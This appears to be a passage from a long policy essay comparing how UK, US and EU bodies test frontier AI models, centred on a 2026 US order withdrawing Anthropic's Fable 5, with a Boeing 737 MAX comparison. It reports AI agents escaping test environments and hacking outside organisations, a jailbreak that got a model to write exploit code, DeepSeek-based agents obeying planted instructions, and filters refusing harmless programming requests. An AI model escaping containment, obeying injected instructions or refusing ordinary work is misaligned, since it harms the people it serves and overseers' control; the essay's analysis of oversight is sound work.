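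Ministers have been more willing to legislate on a narrower danger, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to address it. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) reports that the amendment would let ministers approve testers, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to inspect AI models for weaknesses. The government was thus willing to give a charity a statutory role in testing for one kind of harm, while AISI still needed the labs' permission to test unreleased models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

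## The US testing centre and the June 2026 order to withdraw two models

Most frontier labs are American companies, so the US government can compel them far more easily than the British government can, but the US testing centre is much weaker than AISI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it is still unclear whether officials consulted the centre's experts first.

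### A centre with three names

President Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week as the Bletchley Park summit. It placed the institute inside NIST and gave it no power to stop a release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before public release. Biden had also ordered labs to share their safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that President Trump rescinded that order within hours of returning to office, but the voluntary agreements survived.

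In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The centre continued to test models, but the department told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to resist foreign rules that might burden American companies.

CAISI needed no lab's permission for one of its best-known publications, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, from September 2025. The evaluation compared three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, with the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests,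 compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted for them to find.

This was useful work for a small public body. It also suited the government's message, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and anyone who doubts them can download the same models and repeat the tests.

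Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed up in May 2026, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026), which predicts that testing by the centre would become a practical condition of release without any law requiring it. Loesel warned the same week that such a checkpoint could become a political choke point. By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

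### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that calls the centre "tiny". At the federal salary cap, $10 million would pay for only about half as many technical staff as AISI has.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in November.

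The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. In early June, administration officials told it to stop, according to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The halt may not have been immediate, since a CAISI document on the Chinese company Z.ai gives the company's market value in July. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. AISI also withholds some results, but its reasons don't apply to comparisons like the DeepSeek one.

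Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information, describes a plan to move three senior people to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

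Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both are possible, but the critics' fear carries more weight because the arrangement is informal, and Congress would find it very hard to discover an unwritten instruction.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a policy framework in which OpenAI asks for CAISI to become the government's main evaluator of frontier models and to measure how far AI is improving itself. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

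OpenAI's request counts against the expertise argument, because a lab that thought outsiders couldn't judge its models would be unlikely to ask Congress to fund more outside testers. OpenAI also has a commercial motive. Its framework would write several state AI laws into federal law and then override the states, and one federal tester is easier to deal with than several state ones. But if OpenAI had only wanted a weak overseer, it could have said nothing about the $10 million.

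### From an Amazon report to an export ban

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which labs would share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that big developers may decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, or that the review may be too short to find the danger.

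The order spread the testing among several national security bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, rather than giving CAISI the central role. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites reports that officials had pushed for the traditional security agencies to take charge. That is sensible for hacking, at least, since the NSA has long experience of it. But expertise doesn't seem to have guided all of the order's assignments. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the Treasury got the lead on a new AI and cybersecurity clearinghouse, while offices with much of the government's technical knowledge, such as the national cyber director's, got consulting roles. The White House chief of staff got a role in deciding which models the framework covers.

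A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. The government had helped to test Fable beforehand. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release. The source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government hadn't objected.

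Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable that week, and its researchers found a way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they urged him to speak to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the next day's order to that conversation, though according to Axios at least five other companies had also called senior officials.

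Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

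Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power. Others doubted that the law applied, because people use the models remotely and Anthropic doesn't export them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". No court ruled on the letter, because Anthropic complied and negotiated.

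### What the evidence was and who checked it

Anthropic said the same day that officials had given it only spoken evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit what it found.

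Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight in all, could produce the single exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already well behind the frontier. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service denied access to Fable could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

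The company had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions network defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes dozens of practitioners who thought the controls were misguided. They weren't neutral, because defenders wanted to use the model, but they had the professional experience to tell a routine finding from an alarming one.

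The Center for AI Safety took the government's fear more seriously, reasoning that if users can easily get past Fable's safeguards, the public in effect has Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. This reasoning is sound, but it applies only if a jailbreak unlocks capabilities that Mythos has and weaker models lack. If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, Amazon's jailbreak evidently didn't do this. Anthropic also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

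Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. One official told Axios, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But it was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

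Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations to get an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

The government may well have known more than the lab on some of these points, but officials published none of their evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was based on good intelligence or on irritation with Anthropic. Officials were already very irritated with the company. Earlier in the year, it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk.

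Members of Congress asked in July who in government had assessed the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told them that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of the risks. When they pressed him on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to another part of the department and named CAISI. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review, which he said letters of this kind don't require.

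Kessler did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's report before the letter went out. The public has heard CAISI's view only from Anthropic, which says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is fair, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards the order treated as inadequate. CAISI could settle the matter by publishing its results.

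### Why the ban ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No lab knows how to build those, and many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. By 16 June the talks had reached an impasse.

Anthropic then worked with the government on an improved classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

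Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, supply computing power for their tests, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The promises probably matter more than the classifier in the long run, because they give public testers some of the access and computing power that proponents of the expertise argument assume they can't get.

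Anthropic had already set Fable's filters to refuse many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and the new classifier refuses still more during ordinary programming. If Amazon's discovery was as trivial as Anthropic maintains, users are putting up with the extra refusals for very little extra security. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. That is a little unfair to a company that had only days to respond, though it did find a fix within weeks once the government insisted.

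Neither side had an agreed way of saying how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners, which scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what other available tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

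Amazon's technique would probably score high on the last point, since asking a model to fix faulty software is not an obscure trick. It would score very low on the first if weaker models can do the same. An official who looked only at how simple the trick was would be much more alarmed than one who also ran it on Haiku. The companies selling the models are drafting the scale, which is a drawback, but a government with good testers could adjust it or write its own.

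### Release vetting without published rules

OpenAI had planned a general release of its new GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman announced the change as "bad news" and said the government had requested it. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the government had vetted the partners, and OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

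The Commerce Department didn't have to issue an order this time to OpenAI, which had seen it take a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the two companies' models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for the lists of partners that would get early access to their cyber models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

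In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework that the June order had called for, but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner asks which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments, which AISI had just found it might do.

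Conner had set out the full argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who may have it early and decides when the public gets it. He says the export controls on Anthropic serve as a threat to any lab that refuses. He worries that a president could abuse this system by holding back a company's model while approving a rival's, or by giving one political party early access before an election, and that the public might never learn of it.

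The White House can point out that its order disclaims licensing and that labs hand over their models without being legally required to. Kessler weakened that defence at the July hearing. When asked what would make the next lab come forward, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path.

Think tanks with different politics have reached the same conclusion as Conner, whose think tank is on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is friendlier to the administration's technology policy, describes an involuntary preapproval regime. Cato goes further and thinks the arrangement may be worse than formal licensing, which it also opposes. An agency like the Food and Drug Administration has to decide on technical grounds and allow appeals. The current arrangement falls short of that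 standard, since the labs need permission but can't read the requirements.

It is reasonable for the government to keep its most sensitive tests classified, since a lab could otherwise train its models to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts this but suggests publishing the threshold of compute or ability that triggers a review. The tests may be the framework's most useful part. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that any mandatory system would have to build on a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. The benchmark's value will depend on whether the people running it are competent and whether anyone listens to them.

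### Deciding without the experts

Defenders of the labs can see the June 2026 order as almost a textbook case of step 3 of the expertise argument, in which a badly informed decision-maker does harm. The government removed a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, over a finding that specialists considered routine, and then reportedly asked for a safeguard that nobody can build. Cato stresses that no expert evaluation has been published. This criticism is right on the public evidence, although classified intelligence could still change that conclusion.

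It doesn't follow so easily that labs should keep the final say, and Anthropic, which received the order, didn't conclude that they should. In its statement protesting against the order, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Transformer took a similar position, calling the decision arbitrary but holding that private companies shouldn't decide which risks society has to bear.

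Critics of the labs argue that Washington chose to be badly informed. The sums involved are small by federal standards. At the time of the July hearing, Kessler's bureau was asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, an increase that would fund CAISSI at its current level for almost 18 years. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise immediately. The shortage of talent also cannot explain why the administration fired a director within days or told the centre to stop publishing.

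The critics also argue that a government that feels threatened will use its powers whether or not it understands the technology. This administration had promised to keep out of the industry's way, but according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, it ended up with a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. If even these officials stepped in within days of a warning, an arrangement in which labs alone decide probably wouldn't last, and the practical choice is between informed and uninformed intervention.

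This is the more convincing of the two readings, but it makes too much of the shortage of experts. The government already knew a fair amount in June. Its testers had worked with Anthropic for nearly two years and had examined Fable before its launch. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for its own cyberattacks, so some officials knew firsthand what the model could do. Outside expertise was also easy to get. Moussouris had read Amazon's report and formed an opinion by the day after the order. Giving CAISI ten times the budget wouldn't have helped if Lutnick was free to act without consulting it.

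The best excuse for not asking CAISI first is that officials had to act quickly. If they believed that a hostile state was already using the jailbreak, they couldn't wait for a month of tests, and Conner concedes that another administration might have done much the same. He would let a president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses the decision and the courts can review it. Others, such as Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*, want mandatory vetting before release, which would leave fewer such emergencies. Under Conner's approach, officials could have paused Fable for a few days while CAISI ran Amazon's prompts on it and on some weaker models. Judging by Anthropic's results, that comparison would have needed no rare skill and very little compute.

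## The European AI Office: legal powers and the staff to use them

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has a legal right to inspect a lab's model and a published procedure for restricting one. The British and American governments had neither in 2026. The Commission's AI Office in Brussels has enforced the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but policymakers and AI experts have questioned whether it has enough skilled staff for the job.

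### What the Commission can order

Developers of the most advanced models have the heaviest duties. They must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms such as major cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

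The main powers are in four articles of the Act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a lab's safety documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it test the model. Article 93 lets it ask a lab to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

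The Commission can fine a lab for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, ignoring a requested measure or denying access to a model. A partner at the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that being based in the US does not protect a lab.

Under the Act, a lab assesses its own model and can put it on sale without waiting for approval. Unlike AISI, the Commission can overrule the lab's decision.

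The AI Office would struggle to overrule the developer of an open-weight model. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a comment from the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights. A recall order would have the same weakness.

### How an evaluation would run

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new model could help attackers break into hospital systems, and that the lab's safety report understates the danger. The case could go through seven steps:

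1. The Office talks to the lab about its internal tests and safeguards. The law makes this optional, but the Commission calls such dialogues a "first tool of choice".
2. If talking doesn't settle the matter, the Commission sends a formal request for information, with a deadline.
3. The Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and opens an evaluation. It needs one of two grounds. Either the lab's information was insufficient to judge compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from its scientific panel.
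4. The Commission tells the lab what access to provide, why, and by when.
5. The Office's staff or outside experts test the model.
6. If the results raise a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask for better safeguards. It can also ask the lab to restrict or withdraw the model. The lab may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and end the matter there.
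7. If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it sends the lab its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the access in step 4 could include: the model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the lab's own employees get. It can set a minimum connection speed, which would stop a lab from slowing down a long test until it was useless. It can also make the lab switch off its logs so that the company can't watch what the testers are trying. AISI, by contrast, has to negotiate for each of these.

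A lab that disputed every step could make the process last for months. In an emergency, the same regulation lets the Commission block a model before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the lab has broken the Act. This is the closest European equivalent to the US order that took Fable 5 offline in June, but the Commission, unlike the Commerce Department, would first have to identify a likely breach of a published law.

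### Borrowed experts

The Act is written on the assumption that the Office will not have all the expertise it needs. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts with experience in areas such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve two-year terms, and most work in universities. The panel chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

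Besides advising, the panel can issue alerts that may start an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a lab. The Commission can also appoint panel members as testers without advertising the job. It can find other testers through an open call, a standing list or ordinary public procurement. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the outside help the Commission wants as the panel plus "a pool of highly specialised AI safety firms".

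The Commission may find it harder to get independent experts than skilled ones. When it appoints an expert, it has to consider any contract that person or firm has had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but firms learn to test frontier models largely by working with labs, so the most experienced candidates will often have the most to declare. Such ties don't automatically disqualify a candidate, so the Commission can appoint a firm that has worked for a competitor of the lab under investigation. That lab can also object to the choice of expert.

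Some of the outside capacity to test models doesn't exist yet. In July, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced a call to strengthen the EU's ability to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she gave 2027 as the target for having it in operation, months after the power to test models came into force.

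### The Office's own staff

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports Virkkunen's answer to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. More than 40 of the staff worked in the AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That suggests between 20 and 40 technical staff working on frontier models, compared with more than 100 at AISI. Other units have technical staff too, since the Office hired 27 "technology specialists" in 2024.

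Two units do most of the enforcement, one for regulation and compliance, the other for the risks of the most advanced models. Together they employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued the units needed at least 200 people. The 40 or so posts planned for 2027 would bring the total to about 110.

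McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 people, while The Next Web reports that the Office began enforcement with a team of 36. Neither explains how its figure relates to the 71.

The Office has grown slowly. Transformer reported that in the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 staff and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. If the published totals are close to exact, it had added only about 15 by the following June. Its safety unit still had no head in the autumn of 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced its choice, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, 20 months later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

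Low pay and cumbersome hiring explain much of this, but Transformer found two further causes. Officials feel pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, which a staffing consultant thought was an unwritten political wish rather than a rule. The Office also had a budget of €46.5 million, less than half what AISI started with. Neither cause has much to do with a scarcity of expertise, and the Office has attracted some experts, including Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and Simon Möller from Google.

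Because the Office has so few people, its choice of what to examine matters a great deal. Voss told Bertuzzi that the Office shouldn't waste its energy on "niche concerns" and should work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, had the opposite worry, that dramatic incidents would draw all the effort towards hacking and loss of control and away from fundamental rights. If a lab knows which risks the Office has no time to examine, it has less reason to worry about them.

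### Five months without Mythos

When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI Office had no access to the model. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not secured access. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites a Politico report that some of the Office's officials thought it understaffed and too low in the Commission's hierarchy to handle a major crisis. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

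OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to a new model with similar capabilities. Anthropic relented a few weeks later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the AI Office but is separate from it.

More than three months then passed before testing began, partly because the EU side needed a secure way to use the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. US export controls added to the delay by cutting off foreign users for part of June. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as The Next Web reported in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had received Astra within about a week of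 its release.

ENISA tested neither model before its launch, whereas AISI, which has no legal powers, had tested both. CEPS complained in June that the EU had to ask a private company's permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. CEPS wanted the AI Office to be able to evaluate models' hacking skills itself instead of relying on what developers report.

The Commission has not said whether the powers due to take effect in August made Anthropic more willing to cooperate. Those powers may not have clearly applied to Mythos, because the Act covers models placed on the EU market and Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release.

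### The inquiry into the escaped agents

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 31 July Anthropic said its models had hacked three outside organisations during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both labs that day, two days before its powers took effect.

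Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and used its new power to demand more, as Euronews reported on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the labs but said that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the three topics of the requests: security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape from; evaluation by outsiders; and how labs monitor the use of their models. The scientific panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control.

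Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the hacks had affected any organisation based in the EU.

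Because the attacks were over, the Commission had less reason to hurry than Washington, which had acted against Fable within about a day. It could therefore ask for evidence first, although four months is a long time to spend on documents.

### Does the Act cover a failed test?

Some lawyers think the Commission can't punish the labs, because the attacks happened during testing. The EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research.

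Article 2(6) exempts a model if its developer built it, and put it to use, only for scientific research. A model built to be sold does not fit this exemption well. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads the exemption narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific when it happens on a small scale and under controlled conditions. Pistillo wrote before the summer's hacks, but an agent that attacks strangers' computers over the internet is not under controlled conditions.

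Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act is a bigger problem for the Commission. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market or into service, including work on commercial products, according to an explanatory passage in the Act. If a lab was testing an unreleased model when the agent escaped, it has a good defence. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean planned trials and may not include an accident.

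One possible reply for the Commission is Pistillo's argument that the Act treats a model as being on the market once a lab builds it into a system that its own staff use, even if no customer has seen it. Whether a model counted as being on the market would then depend on the stage it had reached, which the Commission can demand to know.

The other reply is that the breach lay in the risk assessment rather than the test itself. Pistillo notes that Article 55 and the industry's code of practice require labs to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. A lab that sells a model without ever having properly considered that it might escape during testing could have broken that duty. People familiar with the Commission's thinking described something like this to Bloomberg. This looks like the stronger argument, though the lab will answer that a duty to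 assess risks can't bring an activity back under the Act if Article 2(8) excludes it.

In this inquiry, the law is a bigger obstacle than a lack of expertise. The Office's staff knew enough to see that the labs' first documents were inadequate and to ask how the models were contained. If the Commission loses on the exemption, hiring more engineers would not help, and legislators would have to change the Act.

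Skill would matter much more if the Commission ordered its own evaluation. Someone would have to run a powerful agent for days without letting it escape, which AISI, with a larger and more experienced technical team, failed to do in July. The EU took months to arrange secure access to one model for ENISA, so the AI Office should probably borrow AISI's methods or staff before it takes a lab's weights. This is a good reason to be cautious about testing, but not to leave the decision with the labs, since the Commission can demand their evidence and fine them for hiding it.

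The Commission may also hesitate to enforce the Act for reasons unrelated to expertise. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the US government could treat enforcement as an attack on American business. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Both labs in the Commission's first AI Act inquiry are American.

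## Boeing and the FAA: leaving safety judgements to the manufacturer

Governments have been testing frontier AI only since 2023, too short a time to show what happens when a regulator relies on manufacturers for decades. Aviation has a much longer history. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an American airliner's design before anyone can sell or fly it in the United States. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work, because the agency is short of specialists and the employees know the aircraft.

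The FAA kept the final say and issued the certificates itself, so it gave up less control than governments would under the expertise argument. But by late 2016 Boeing's employees were making most of the judgements behind the certificate for a new airliner, the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

### How Boeing came to approve its own work

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as delegates to check designs on its behalf, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a scheme that authorises whole companies instead. Boeing then appointed and managed its own delegates, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing still paid the delegates and gave them their orders.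 They also now communicated with the FAA's engineers through managers, so the agency had far fewer questions to answer but heard about fewer problems.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and focus on those that were new or critical to safety. In practice it delegated nearly everything, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

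An FAA office of 45 staff, including 24 engineers, oversaw about 1,500 delegates at Boeing, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. That is more than 60 delegates for each engineer, and the engineers also had to approve whatever the FAA had not delegated. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff assigned to it, some of them new to the job.

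Boeing's share of the work grew as the MAX project went on. The FAA began by delegating 28 of 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The panel found that the FAA had at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for a new piece of flight-control software, but later delegated that to Boeing.

### MCAS and its hazard rating

The software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had based the MAX on a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. To compete with Airbus's A320neo, Boeing fitted larger engines in a different position, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. MCAS corrected this by automatically turning the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

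Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS "minor", which allowed it to happen once in 1,000 flight hours. It rated MCAS switching on when it shouldn't, outside the normal range of flying conditions, as "hazardous", which allowed it at most once in 10 million hours. But Boeing assumed that the plane would be in those conditions only a thousandth of the time, so MCAS itself could go wrong once in 10,000 hours (1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000). The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this approach was not standard in the industry. US accident investigators later reported that Boeing had rated the same failure in ordinary flight only "major", one level below hazardous.

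These ratings depended on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser a little over one degree. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The panel found no studies to support the figure, and a NASA experiment with airline pilots had found much longer reaction times even for faults the pilots expected.

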